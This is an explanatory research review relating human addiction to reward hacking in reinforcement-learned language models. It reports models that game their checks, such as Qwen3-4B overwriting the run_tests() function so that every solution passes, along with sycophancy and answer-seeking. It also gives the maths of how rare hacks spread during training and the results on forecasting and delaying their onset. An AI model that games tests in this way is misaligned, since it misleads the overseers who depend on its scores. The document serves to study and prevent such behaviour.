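# Exploration as a precondition of reward hijacking in humans and reinforcement learners

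## What it means for a reward to take over behaviour, and why first experience matters

Reward hijacking happens when a source of reward takes over behaviour while bypassing what the reward normally tracks. In drug addiction, a familiar human example, the drug produces the brain's response to something good when nothing good has happened. In machines, it happens when engineers train an AI system by scoring its work and the system drifts towards whatever raises the score, whether or not the work gets done. In both cases, reward acts on things the learner has already done, so someone who has never taken cocaine has learned nothing from its effects, and a program that has never cheated on a test has never been rewarded for cheating.

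Most people may avoid addiction only because they never took a first dose of an addictive drug, and would have become addicted if they had. Or they may care enough about their work, families and health that they would have avoided addiction even after trying the drug. The same two explanations could apply to an AI system that doesn't cheat, and they lead to very different conclusions about how far to trust it.

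### The basic terms, in one machine and one person

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that deals with learning from reward. In the introduction to their standard textbook, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto distinguish it from other kinds of machine learning by the fact that nobody tells the learner which actions to take. The learner has to find out which actions bring reward by trying them.

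The *reward signal* is the quantity that drives this learning, either a number in a training program or a teaching signal in the brain. The *policy* is the learner's current tendencies, written as a probability for each action in each situation. A simple trained policy does not check the reward before it acts. The forum thread *When is reward ever the optimization target* gives an example. A small network chooses between two arms of a slot machine, only the left one pays, and the network is trained until it chooses left every time. When training stops and the payoffs are swapped, the network still chooses left, because the reward shaped its tendencies only during training.

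The experiment in *Steering RL Training* rewarded Qwen3-4B, a small open language model, for solving programming exercises. A function called `run_tests()` checked each solution. The model could replace this function by writing its own with the same name, and its version could approve any solution. The prompt mentioned `run_tests()` in one short sentence and gave no hint that the model could replace it.

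A *rollout* is one complete attempt at a task, sampled from the policy during training. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the training cycle for language models. The current model generates answers, a scoring system rates them, and an update makes the actions in well-scored answers more likely and those in badly scored answers less likely. The updated model then generates the next batch. This is *on-policy training*, in which the learner uses only rollouts it has just produced. Some other methods also learn from stored past experience.

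Before any training that rewarded the trick, Qwen3-4B used or attempted it in 0.09% of its answers, about one in 1,100. By roughly step 80 to 100 of training, answers that passed only the model's own fake tests outnumbered correct ones in every run that *Steering RL Training* reports. On evaluation problems afterwards, the model cheated about 79% of the time. In another 14% of cases, it solved the problem correctly but still overwrote the test function.

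Behaviour like this, which earns high measured reward without doing what the designer intended, is called a *reward hack*. A hack's *base rate* is the share of rollouts that contain it before any training rewards it. The 0.09% includes failed attempts, so the strict base rate was if anything lower. A hack's *onset* is the step at which it becomes common. Hacks don't have to involve tampering with code. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* includes a medical chat task in which the same small model earns its reward through sycophancy.

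A woman's friend offers her cocaine at a party. She has never taken it, but she has expectations from stories she has heard. If she accepts, what she learns depends on the *prediction error*, the difference between the reward she receives and the reward she expected. If she expected a mild lift and felt a far larger one, the large positive error would strengthen what led up to it, which was saying yes to this friend in this sort of room. Lambert describes the counterpart in machine learning, where the learner corrects its prediction of future reward using the difference between that prediction and what then occurred.

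Cocaine is also the nearest thing in ordinary life to *wireheading*, which means acting directly on one's own reward signal rather than on what it normally tracks. The word evokes a wire run into the brain's reward centre. A program that overwrote its own stored score would be a pure case in a machine. Replacing the test function comes close because it tampers with what produces the score, whereas flattering a patient is a reward hack but not wireheading.

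Both learners found the new reward through *exploration*, which means trying actions whose reward the learner has not yet experienced, by chance or on purpose. Qwen3-4B explored by chance, because a policy that samples its actions from probabilities occasionally produces an unusual one, while the woman at the party explored on purpose, with some help. Sutton and Barto describe a standing tension between favouring actions that have produced reward before, which a learner must do to collect much reward, and trying new ones, which is the only way to discover better actions.

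It follows that a reward can reinforce a behaviour only after the learner has sampled that behaviour and received the reward for it. This rule, the *exploration condition*, is central to the subject, and both the sampling and the reward are necessary. *Steering RL Training* includes a comparison run on the same exercises with the loophole closed, so that a fake test function received no reward. That model started from the same weights as the others, but its occasional odd answers went unrewarded and did not become a habit, and it ended with a hacking rate of about zero.

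### Where the question arose

Alex Turner, a researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what people intend), raised the issue in a 2022 essay arguing against the belief that training by reward naturally produces agents that pursue reward for its own sake. That belief rests partly on convergence theorems, which state conditions under which a learner is guaranteed to learn the best possible policy for its reward.

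Turner observed that such a guarantee, taken at face value, would let your learning algorithm force you into addiction. His example was value iteration, a method that keeps a table of how good each situation is and repeatedly passes value back from each situation to the ones that lead to it. If cocaine on the other side of the world is rewarding enough, its value eventually reaches your current situation, and you set off to find it. But a real agent that tried every action at least once would soon kill itself, so no sensible agent explores thoroughly enough for the guarantee to apply.

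In the discussion under the essay, one participant pointed out that complete exploration would include taking every addictive drug many times, so people who avoid addiction do so partly because they haven't explored everything. Another objected that gaps in exploration protect a learner only if reward and task agree almost perfectly in everything the learner does. If small discrepancies are everywhere, the learner will run into them through ordinary behaviour. Later experience with coding models supports this objection.

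Turner later added that the essay addresses model-free policy-gradient training, which works by trial and error without using an internal model to predict consequences. Seth Herd, replying in *When is reward ever the optimization target*, took this to mean that the claim does not cover people, who plan with such a model at least some of the time, particularly for important decisions. Someone can think about cocaine before ever trying it, and may seek it out or avoid it as a result.

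### Three claims that run together

The claim that a reward can hijack a learner's behaviour only after the learner has experienced it can be read as a statement about mechanism, a statement about the population, or a prediction about AI. Each reading needs separate evidence.

The mechanical claim is that reward cannot reinforce a behaviour the learner has never tried. This is close to true by construction for on-policy training, because the update uses only the rollouts. Similarly, cocaine's own effects teach nothing to someone who has not taken it. The claim does not establish how likely the first try is, and it applies only to learning from reward. Instruction, imitation and reasoning can all lead a learner to a behaviour for which it has never received a reward, and reward can then take over.

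The claim about people is that most of those who are not addicted were never exposed to the drug. But people who are not addicted have quite different histories. Some never had an *exposure opportunity*, meaning an occasion on which they could have taken the drug, whether or not they did. Some had opportunities and declined them. Others took the drug, perhaps several times, and did not become addicted. The mechanical claim is compatible with any split between these groups, but the claim about people would be undermined if the last group turned out to be very large. If many people declined, lack of exposure would describe them correctly but would not explain much, because we would still want to know why they declined.

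The forecast that trained AI systems will stay free of reward hijacking because they will never stumble into it has already failed for reward hacks in general. Qwen3-4B started out hacking in one answer in 1,100, with no instruction to cheat. Larger systems also hack rewards. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), the technical report on Xiaomi's model family, describes a tendency towards reward hacking in early experiments and warns that training can reinforce such behaviour, raising scores without improving the work. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) found that nearly every coding model he tested tried to obtain the answers to hard problems instead of deriving them. He thinks the models learned this shortcut in training environments that leaked answers.

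A narrower forecast still holds for particular models in particular environments. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov trained two open models on coding tasks with loopholes and told them nothing about the hacks. Both models found their first hacks fairly easily, but one, Kimi K2.5, never found a hack in one of the environments. Yudelson and Ivanov acknowledge that their training of Kimi may have been less well tuned. They also note that Anthropic reportedly had great difficulty getting its Claude models to find hacks through exploration without prompting or preparatory documents about hacking. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, which used about 750 coding problems and 26 types of exploit, reports that Qwen models learned to hack very slowly unless explicitly asked to look for hacks.

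That last result is surprising given how quickly Qwen3-4B learned to hack. EleutherAI suspects that Qwen 3 models tend not to transfer hacking from one coding problem to another. If so, a single trick that works on every exercise would be about the easiest hack for them to learn, and much easier than 26 different exploits.

A reinforcement learner can also get far more chances than a person to try something, which makes the analogy with people less reassuring. A person might have a handful of occasions to try cocaine in a lifetime. The Qwen3-4B runs lasted 200 steps with a batch size of 256, which comes to about 51,000 attempts in some three hours if the batch size counts rollouts. With that many attempts, even a behaviour that is unlikely on any single attempt is much more likely to occur at least once.

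None of this settles whether AI systems will come to pursue reward for its own sake. Yudelson and Ivanov think their models learned a set of hacking strategies and a mild inclination to use them, but no general drive to maximise reward. So a model can find many separate hacks through exploration without coming to pursue reward itself.

### Lack of exposure or formed values

The first explanation of restraint is lack of exposure. On this view, the main difference between people who are addicted and people who aren't is what has happened to them. The second explanation is *formed values*: stable learned concerns, such as care for one's work or family, that guide choice and can weigh against pursuing a source of reward. Turner's essay allows for both. He makes the point about unforced exploration, but also argues that people mostly avoid wireheading because, given their values, they don't want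 to become what it would make them.

We can't tell which of the two accounts is right by watching people who abstain, because both predict abstinence as long as nobody takes the drug. Their predictions differ when a person's first experience of the drug isn't their own choice. An everyday example is a surgical patient who wakes with morphine already in the drip.

If people avoid takeover mainly because they have never been exposed to the drug, forced exposure should lead to takeover in a large share of them, whoever they were beforehand. The outcome should depend on the strength of the drug, the number of doses and perhaps biology, and knowing about someone's job or marriage should help little in predicting it. If people are protected mainly by the values they have already formed, the drug may feel just as good and the prediction error may be just as large, but most people should go back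 to their lives when the supply stops. Those who keep seeking it should more often be people with little to go back to, and taking away a person's other sources of satisfaction should make takeover more likely.

Values can act before the first dose as well as after it, which complicates this test. Suppose the woman at the party refuses every offer for twenty years because she is afraid of losing her job, but then a hospital gives her an opioid and she becomes addicted. Her values would have protected her only by keeping her from being exposed. Her case would count against the idea that values hold *after* exposure, but not against the idea that they prevent it.

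The two explanations are even harder to tell apart in a trained model. Suppose earlier training has made a model honest, in the sense that it very rarely produces a hack. That low probability limits its exposure to hacks, and it is also the only visible evidence of whatever values the model has. Anthropic's reported difficulty in getting Claude to find hacks fits either explanation. In EleutherAI's experiment, a Qwen model learned hacks faster when asked to look for them, as the exposure account predicts. But the request also made hacking the assigned task, so a model inclined to follow instructions would have had no reason to avoid it. A cleaner test would put rewarded hacks into the model's experience without requesting or approving them, then measure whether they become more frequent.

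## Why policy-gradient training cannot reinforce a hack it never samples

Policy-gradient methods update a model after each batch of rollouts, and the update rule implies that training can reinforce a hack only if the model samples it. We can also use the rule to work out how long a rare hack takes to spread once the model starts producing it, which matters just as much in practice.

### The update rule

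REINFORCE is the simplest of these methods. For each sampled attempt, the training program works out which change to the parameters would make that attempt more likely. It multiplies this change by the amount by which the attempt's reward beat the average, which is negative for a below-average attempt, and then averages over the batch. Jordan, Neumann and colleagues (2024), in *The Cliff of Overcommitment with Policy Gradient Step Sizes*, write the result as

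ĝ = (1/k) × Σᵢ (Gᵢ − b) Ψᵢ

Here k is the number of attempts, Gᵢ is the reward for attempt i, and b is a baseline, often an estimate of the average reward. The difference Gᵢ − b is the attempt's *advantage*. Ψᵢ is the gradient of the attempt's log-probability, the direction of parameter change that raises that log-probability fastest. The program moves the parameters by ĝ times a step size, η.

The sum has one term for each attempt in the batch. If no attempt contains a fake test function, no term pushes towards writing one, however much reward it would have earned.

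Even a sampled attempt contributes nothing if its advantage is zero. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, trained a small Qwen model to find paths through a star-shaped graph with ten branches of ten nodes each. The model found no correct paths at the start, and ordinary training didn't change that. Three methods intended for scarce rewards, which credited intermediate steps, measured progress with a second model, or favoured varied answers, also failed. On a smaller graph that the model already solved about 20% of the time, ordinary training and all three other methods worked.

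Prakash and Buvanesh overcame the barrier by mixing in an equal number of easier graphs, with five branches of five nodes. The model eventually solved the large graphs too. Graphs with only two branches, or with paths of only two nodes, didn't help, because the model learned shortcuts that failed on the large graphs.

A hack that the model never samples contributes nothing of its own to the update, but training can still make it more likely by rewarding behaviour that is similar enough. A model that would never stumble on an elaborate exploit directly might reach it through a simpler one.

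### How long a rare hack takes to spread

Suppose a model has only two options, hacking with probability p and working honestly with probability 1 − p. The network gives hacking a raw score z, called a *logit*, which the softmax function turns into a probability. With two options, p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Let D be the average reward for hacking minus the average reward for working honestly.

When the model hacks, raising z increases the log-probability of what it just did at the rate 1 − p. When it works honestly, raising z decreases that log-probability at the rate p. Weighting each case by its frequency and its advantage, A, gives the expected gradient on the logit:

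p(1 − p)A(hack) − (1 − p)pA(honest) = p(1 − p)D

The baseline cancels out of the expression for the average push towards hacking. That leaves p, the probability that an attempt contains the hack, and D, the difference in average reward between attempts with and without it. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) derive the same expression for good and bad answers in *Rate or Fate?*. If p is 1 in 1,000, the average push is only about a thousandth of D, because 999 attempts in 1,000 contain no hack.

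A small change in z changes p by p(1 − p) times as much, so p grows at the rate ηD[p(1 − p)]². While the hack is rare, this rate is close to ηDp². A hack with a small starting probability p₀ therefore takes a time of roughly 1/(ηDp₀) to become common, so one that starts out ten times rarer takes about ten times as long.

In the exact solution of the equation, with time measured in units of 1/(ηD), a hacking rate that starts at 1 in 1,000 takes about 1,013 units to reach one half, and about 905 of those pass before it reaches 1 in 100. A chart of the rate would look flat for most of the run and then climb steeply, even though the same equation applied throughout.

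With more than two options, a rare behaviour can do worse than this. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) gives an example with three actions. When the best action started at 5% and the runner-up at 1%, training came close to the best policy within 100 iterations. When the best action started at 1% and the runner-up at 5%, the best action lost probability at first, and training needed more than 7,000 iterations to escape. The runner-up occurred more often, so it grew first and took probability from the other two actions.

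Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, prove that such a detour can last arbitrarily long if the best output starts out rare enough. Without a competing output that earns a middling reward, they show that the time is at most on the order of 1/p. Honest work that scores fairly well can therefore delay the learning of a rare hack that would score better. But a common hack with a middling reward can delay the learning of good work in the same way.

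### Comparing attempts within a group

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a widely used method for training language models on automatically scored tasks. The model makes N attempts at the same problem. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward, then divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

If one attempt in a group of 16 hacks and earns 1, while the other 15 are honest, fail and earn 0, the average reward is 1/16 and the standard deviation is √15/16. The hack's advantage is then √15, or about 3.9, and each failed attempt's is about −0.26. A lone success in a group of N has an advantage of √(N − 1), which follows from a formula that *When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) proves for rewards of 0 and 1. *SPPO* (2026) uses a slightly different standard deviation, which gives 3.75 for the hack in the group of 16.

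GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation makes the lone hack's advantage about four times larger than the 0.94 it would otherwise be. The advantage shrinks as hacks become more common. If eight of the 16 attempts are hacks, each hack's advantage is only 1.

Rad and colleagues find that with an error-free reward, GRPO changes the growth rate of a behaviour with a small probability p from p² to p^(3/2). The delay would then scale with 1/√p, so it would be only ten times as long for a hack a hundred times rarer. But their derivation uses exact averages, as if the groups were very large. In groups of 16, a hack with a probability of 1 in 1,000 is missing from about 98% of groups. For groups of size N, the average update to the hack's logit is roughly p√(N − 1), still proportional to p. GRPO therefore speeds up the early growth of a very rare hack by a constant factor, and the delay still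 scales with 1/p.

The division also discards the size of the reward difference. If 15 attempts earn 0.50 and the hack earns 0.51, the hack's advantage is still about 3.9. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that with only two attempts in a group, only the sign of the difference remains. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) describes how this can go wrong in training, with a small side reward dominating the advantages when every attempt in a group fails at the main task.

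When every attempt in a group earns the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that group. A hack therefore can't gain on a problem that honest attempts always solve. It gains most on hard problems. Suppose the hack always passes and honest attempts pass with probability h. If the hack is rare and the group is large, its average advantage exceeds that of honest attempts by √((1 − h)/h), which is about 0.33 when honest attempts pass 90% of the time, 1 when they pass half the time, and 3 when they pass 10% of the time.

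On easier problems, the hack also competes with honest solutions that earn full marks. In the model that Rad and colleagues analyse, when several kinds of answer are equally good, the one with the highest starting probability eventually dominates. This favours honest solutions as long as the learner can already do the task.

### Rare compared with never

If each attempt contains a hack with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one hack in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The table shows this chance for a run of 200 steps with 256 rollouts each, assuming p stays at its starting value.

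| Chance of a hack per rollout | At least one in a step | At least one in 200 steps | Expected number in 200 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 1,000 | 23% | over 99.9% | 51 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2.5% | 99.4% | 5 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.26% | 40% | 0.5 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.026% | 5% | 0.05 |

At a sampling rate of 1 in 1,000, the first hack will probably appear within a few steps. At 1 in a million, about 19 runs in 20 would finish without one. At 1 in 10,000, the hack will almost certainly occur, but five occurrences may be too few to make it more frequent. That depends on the step size and on how much more reward the hack earns than honest work.

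*The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) notes that a softmax never gives any option a probability of exactly zero. But many programs don't sample from the full softmax. Top-p sampling, a common setting, keeps the most likely next tokens (words or pieces of words) until their probabilities add up to, say, 95%, and discards the rest. A token with a 1% chance can be discarded. If a hack has to begin with that token, the model can't produce the hack at that point, no matter how many attempts it makes. Rad and colleagues show that zero is an absorbing state, meaning that training that starts at zero stays there.

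Failing to observe a hack does not show that training will never sample one. Wu and colleagues calculate that zero successes in 8,192 independent samples rule out, with 95% confidence, only probabilities above about 1 in 2,700. At that rate, the 200-step run in the table would contain about 19 hacks. Smaller samples rule out much less. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) followed 3,795 problems on which a model's first eight attempts had all failed, and by the end of training the model had solved about 65% of them at least once.

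Reinforcement learning can make very rare successes much more common, as Wu and colleagues found with dice puzzles. The base model solved none of the puzzles on a single attempt, 54% given 2,048 attempts at each, and all of them given 8,192. After reinforcement learning, the model solved 18% on a single attempt and all of them within 32 attempts.

Training can also make behaviours disappear from the samples. One trained model in the same work solved 48 questions that its base model had never solved within the sampling budget, but failed on 175 that the base model had solved. *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (2026) traces such losses to the first step of a solution. Late in training, a model completed one type of solution 1.8% of the time when sampling freely and 21.2% of the time when given the first step. So a hack can be absent from the rollouts even though the model could still carry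 it out if given the first step.

### Why perfect sampling would not be enough

If the training program could calculate the exact average over every possible output instead of relying on samples, every hack would contribute to every update. But the expression p(1 − p)D describes this case, and it is still tiny when p is tiny.

Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, prove a general result of this kind. For a prompt x, the size of the exact gradient satisfies

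‖∇V(x)‖ ≤ 6 × L × γ(x) × STD(x)^(2/3)

V(x) is the average reward on the prompt, L is the length of the output in tokens, and γ(x) measures how strongly the model's logits respond to changes in its parameters. STD(x) is the standard deviation of the reward across the model's outputs. When nearly all the outputs get the same reward, the gradient is close to zero, even if that reward is very low and a much higher one is possible.

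If the hack earns a reward of 1 and everything else earns 0, the standard deviation of the reward is √(p(1 − p)). When p is one in a million, that is about 0.001, and raising it to the power 2/3 gives about 0.01. The theorem's upper limit on the gradient is therefore far larger than the one-millionth gradient that the two-option formula gives, but it holds for language models in general, without reducing the choice to two options.

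To rule out poor sampling as the cause, Razin and colleagues built classification tasks with few enough possible answers to compute the gradient exactly. They first trained networks to spread their guesses over several labels, then rewarded a label outside that set. Reinforcement learning failed to reach a high reward in a reasonable time, while supervised training, which shows the network the correct label, reached one quickly.

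For a simplified linear model, they also prove that reinforcement learning takes time at least on the order of 1/STD², while supervised learning takes at most on the order of ln(1/STD). For a rare hack, STD² is about p, so this is the same 1/p delay. When p is one in a million, the bounds are about 1,000,000 and 7, before constant factors. Their language experiments used small, older models such as GPT-2, and the effect may be larger or smaller in current ones.

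### When a mistaken reward does harm

Every reward hack depends on an error in the reward. Shang and colleagues classify these errors as harmful, benign or beneficial, and show that how an error is classified can depend on the initial policy.

An error on an output that the initial policy hardly ever produces is benign. The proof compares two runs from the same starting point, one with the correct reward and one with a reward that is wrong only on a set of outputs with total initial probability p. The two policies stay within a distance ε of each other up to training time T if

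p ≤ 2ε / (Δe^(10B²T))

Here Δ is the largest reward error and B is the largest size of the feature vectors that describe the outputs. Because of the exponential, this guarantee covers only short training runs. With Δ = 2, B = 1 and ε = 0.01, a training time of 1 requires p to be below about 1 in 2.2 million. Doubling the training time lowers the limit to about 1 in 49 billion. The limit is conservative and the actual danger may grow more slowly, but an error that is benign in a short run may become harmful in a longer one.

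A high reward for a bad output is harmful when the policy produces that output often enough to learn from it. A middling reward can also do harm by drawing the policy towards a mediocre output and keeping it there. Shang and colleagues tested this by training Qwen3-1.7B to satisfy two constraints in each answer. When one constraint was much easier for the model at the start, giving half marks for satisfying either one could lead it to learn only the easy one, whereas rewarding only fully correct answers could lead it to learn both. Giving a mediocre output no reward is technically an error if the output has some merit, but the error is beneficial in this case.

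The benign category has less support outside the theory. When Shang and colleagues tried to predict which reward models would train a language model well, giving less weight to errors on improbable outputs didn't consistently improve the predictions.

A hack affects training differently from checker errors spread evenly over wrong answers. Rad and colleagues show that if a checker passes good answers more often than bad ones, noise slows learning but doesn't reverse it. Their experiments on Python problems with artificial noise matched this. A hack, however, is a bad answer that the checker passes every time. A test suite could reject nearly every wrong program and still approve any program that overwrites the tests. The checker's overall error rate looks very low as long as that exploit is rare.

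### Guarantees that assume endless trying

The classic convergence theorems for Q-learning and other methods that keep a table of action values assume that the learner tries every action in every situation infinitely often. Under that assumption, a low starting probability of trying a hack does not prevent the learner from eventually finding it.

Theorems about policy gradients instead require the policy to stay sufficiently random during training. *Behind the Myth of Exploration in Policy Gradients* (Bolland, Lambrechts and Ernst, 2024) explains that people often misread this as a need to sample everything infinitely often. Softmax policies don't guarantee enough randomness for fast convergence, though some proofs show that they eventually reach the best action. *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (2024) proves that the shortfall in reward shrinks in proportion to 1/t for problems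 with a single situation and several actions. But the constant factor can be very large, and in a bad case the learner stays on a plateau for a time on the order of 1/p, where p is the best action's starting probability. A training run of a few hundred steps may end long before the guarantee becomes useful.

Value iteration avoids the problem of sampling altogether. The programmer supplies a complete description of what each action leads to and how much reward it brings, and each update sets the value of a situation s by one rule:

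V(s) ← the largest value, over all actions, of [r + γV(s′)]

The reward for the action is r, the next situation is s′, and γ is a discount factor slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. To put numbers on Turner's cocaine example, suppose γ is 0.99, the drug is 100 steps away, and taking it brings a reward of 1,000. After enough updates, the journey has a value of about 366 at the agent's starting point. Staying at home forever with a reward of 1 per step has a value of 100, so the agent sets off for the drug even though it has never taken it.

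It can do this because the drug's reward was in the description from the start. A policy-gradient learner has no such description, so the value of an action it has never tried cannot affect its current choices. This protection comes from the learning method, so it is weaker in learners that can plan with a model of reward.

### What raises or lowers the chance of a hack

Training programs often include terms that encourage or restrain exploration. An *entropy bonus* rewards the policy for staying random, with a strength α. A *KL penalty* charges the policy for moving away from a reference policy, usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning, with a strength λ. With both included, the expected gradient on the hack's logit in the two-option case becomes

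p(1 − p) × [D + α ln((1 − p)/p) − λ(z − z₀)]

where z₀ is the logit in the reference policy. Both terms sit inside the brackets, so the factor p shrinks them along with D. With p at 1 in 1,000 and α at 0.01, the entropy bonus adds about 0.07 to D. That hardly shortens the wait for a hack worth a full point.

An entropy bonus can still matter by keeping the policy from settling too early. Jordan and colleagues trained agents in a small world with a nearby goal worth 1 and a distant one worth 10. When the step size was too large, the policy quickly became almost deterministic and could get stuck on poor behaviour for a long time. Settling early keeps the model from reaching the hack if the hack is the distant goal, but keeps the model exploiting it if it is the nearby one.

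*Temperature* changes p directly, because the program divides the logits by it before sampling. In the two-option case, a temperature of 1.5 turns a chance of 1 in 1,000 into about 1 in 100, while 0.6 turns it into about 1 in 100,000. In a language model, a higher temperature spreads the extra randomness over a vast number of possible outputs, most of them useless. Razin and colleagues found that neither higher temperatures nor entropy bonuses improved the reward their models reached. Extra randomness might help more when a hack needs only one or two unusual tokens.

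The KL penalty mainly limits how far a hack can spread. Wu and colleagues give the best policy under a penalty of weight λ. When the reward is 0 or 1, that policy multiplies the odds of rewarded outputs by e^(1/λ), so a hack that starts at exactly zero probability stays there at any λ. Suppose instead that the hack starts at 1 in 1,000 and only it earns reward. It ends at about 0.3% with λ at 1, 13% with λ at 0.2, and 96% with λ at 0.1. Prakash and Buvanesh describe 0.001 as the current standard setting, which in this calculation hardly restrains the hack.

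Demonstration data avoids the factor p. If supervised training shows the model an example of the hack, the gradient on the logit is 1 − p, which is almost 1 for a rare hack. At 1 in 1,000, one demonstration therefore raises the logit about a thousand times as much as a rollout does on average when D is 1. Supervised training on demonstrations of honest work lowers p.

A few demonstrations can make a difference. On one of their datasets, Razin and colleagues gave a model a short supervised phase, with 1% of the usual examples and 40% of the usual training steps. Reinforcement learning then reached 96% of the reward it achieved after the full supervised phase. They were trying to teach useful behaviour, but the same calculation applies to a hack, so a few examples of cheating in the supervised data could be enough to start one that the model would otherwise almost never have sampled.

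## How base rates predict which hacks appear in training

If the 1/p rule holds in practice, developers could sample a model a few thousand times before training, count the hacks, and estimate how soon the most common one will spread. Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 recorded enough detail to check this. Base rates do help predict onset, but a simple count of attempts can be badly misleading.

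### From one answer in 1,100 to most of them

The Qwen3-4B experiment used 992 programming problems of medium or high difficulty, excluding any that the model had solved in all 16 tries. The model solved about 20% of the remaining problems. Each training step sampled 16 answers to each of 16 problems and updated the model with GRPO. An answer in the right format earned 0.5 points. Passing the tests earned 3 more, whether the tests were the real ones or the model's own.

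At the base rate of 0.09%, each step's 256 answers contain an average of about 0.23 hacks or attempts, so the first should appear after four or five steps on average. The chance of at least one is about 90% by step 10 and 99% by step 20. Hacks didn't outnumber correct answers until about step 80 to 100. Even at the base rate, about 18 hacks or attempts would have occurred by step 80.

Most of the delay was therefore amplification, the time training took to make a behaviour common after the model first produced it. The two-option calculation predicts the same pattern, because a hack that starts at 1 in 1,000 stays below 1 in 100 for almost nine-tenths of the time to onset.

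This reading assumes that most of the counted attempts could earn the reward. If only one in ten could, the first rewarded hack would appear after about 43 steps on average, and that wait would account for roughly half of the delay.

The 79% hacking rate after training comes from an evaluation in which the test function had one of ten names, so the model had done more than memorise one name. Near the end of some runs, answers that only overwrote the tests replaced answers that also solved the problem.

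The experimenters also tried two other prompt wordings and two other loopholes, and the model learned to hack within 200 steps each time. The final hacking rate was only about 21% with a prompt that explained what the test function checked. They ran each of these variations once, so the lower rate could be due to chance.

### Attempts that earn nothing

Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, used nearly the same settings to train two other small models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B. The problems came from the same programming site, the rewards were the same, and the models could again replace the tests. They did this in a large share of their answers from the first step. Given this base rate of attempts, hacking should have taken over almost immediately.

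The models' behavior went through three phases. During roughly the first ten steps, they often rewrote the tests, but the new tests still contained real checks that their own solutions failed. From about step 10 to step 25, they mostly went back to trying to solve the problems, with little success. They then returned to rewriting the tests, this time with tests that any solution would pass, and this soon dominated training. The pattern appeared with five random seeds in both models. By the end, Phi-4-mini hacked in 99.9% of its answers on the evaluation problems and Llama in 78.9%.

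The update rule explains the first decline in rewrite attempts. A failed rewrite earns no more than an honest failure and less than an honest success, so training does not reinforce it. The relevant base rate is the rate of hacks that earn the reward, which in these models was far lower than the rate of attempts.

The origin of the successful version is less clear. Wu and Tang suggest that the models learned more about what passes from the honest attempts in the middle phase, which made the later hacks more effective. A simpler possibility is that the successful version occurred occasionally from the start and took about 25 steps to become common. If so, it should appear in a few answers from the first ten steps.

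Hacking also took over sooner here than in the Qwen3-4B experiment, at around step 25 rather than steps 80 to 100. The attempt rates would predict this order, although the models also differ in other ways.

The timing also depends on how much reward honest work earns. When Wu and Tang switched to easier problems, Phi-4-mini kept solving them honestly and never returned to hacking, while Llama, which solved fewer of them, did return. In another test, they capped the number of correct answers that could contribute to each update, at values from 50 down to 10. Lower caps shortened the honest phase in both models. In the update rule, honest success reduces D, the difference in average reward between hacking and honest work.

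### Forecasting onset before training

In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) tried to predict the onset of hacking in a training run without carrying out that run. They defined onset as the first step at which at least half of the rollouts hack. They collected 325 runs of Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters. Most of the runs used the test-overwriting loophole, and 20 used a second one.

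The initial hacking rate alone did not determine onset. A model that hacked more often before training could take longer to reach the halfway mark than one that hacked less. The same starting model also reached it at very different times depending on the learning rate, the order of the problems, and the number of answers per problem. Even runs with identical settings differed. Deng and colleagues therefore predict a range of onset times for each complete set of training settings, which they call a recipe.

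The SimHack method starts by measuring the untrained model on each problem separately. For the test-overwriting loophole, the model answered each of the 992 problems 1,024 times, and the answers were sorted into correct answers, hacks and everything else. This produced about a million answers, roughly 20 times as many as the Qwen3-4B experiment generated in a 200-step run. But it involves no training, and the same measurements can be reused for every training recipe that starts from that model.

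The initial rates are not enough to predict how training will change them. SimHack therefore uses a small number of complete runs (ten runs of the smaller model in the main test) to estimate how the chances of hacks and correct answers on all other problems change when a hack or a correct answer on one problem is rewarded.

SimHack then simulates the planned run step by step:

1. It takes the problems scheduled for that step and draws answers from the current probabilities.
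2. It weights each answer by how far its reward beats the average for that problem, as GRPO does.
3. It adjusts the probabilities for every problem, using the effects learned from the smaller model.

After 100 simulated runs, it has a distribution of onset times.

Deng and colleagues tested this on eight recipes for the larger model, with ten real runs of each. The predicted median onset was off by 11.3% on average, and the predicted and actual rankings of the recipes had a correlation of 0.85. Estimates from five real runs of each recipe were less accurate, with an average error of 23.5% and a rank correlation of 0.67. Onset varies so much between runs that five is a small sample, whereas simulated runs take almost no compute, which makes it practical to run many of them.

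The averages slightly understate both methods' errors because they include a recipe with a lower learning rate, for which both methods predicted onset with exactly zero error. This is probably because its runs never reached onset and so all counted as ending at the final step. Without that recipe, the average errors are about 12.9% and 26.9%. SimHack's advantage also nearly disappeared when predicting the step by which a fifth of the runs would have reached onset.

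Several results fit the earlier reasoning about rare hacks. Hacking began sooner when the model generated more answers per problem. Going from 16 to 64 answers on each of 16 problems raises the total per step from 256 to 1,024, so a rare hack appears four times as often per step. Hacking also began sooner when easy problems came first. Deng and colleagues suggest that this order leaves the hard problems until late in training, when few correct answers compete with hacks. Wu and Tang's limits on correct answers had a similar effect.

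The order of the problems can also delay hacking. Deng and colleagues used SimHack to choose four promising orderings, then tried them in real training. The onset of hacking came 96.6% later on average than with four standard orderings.

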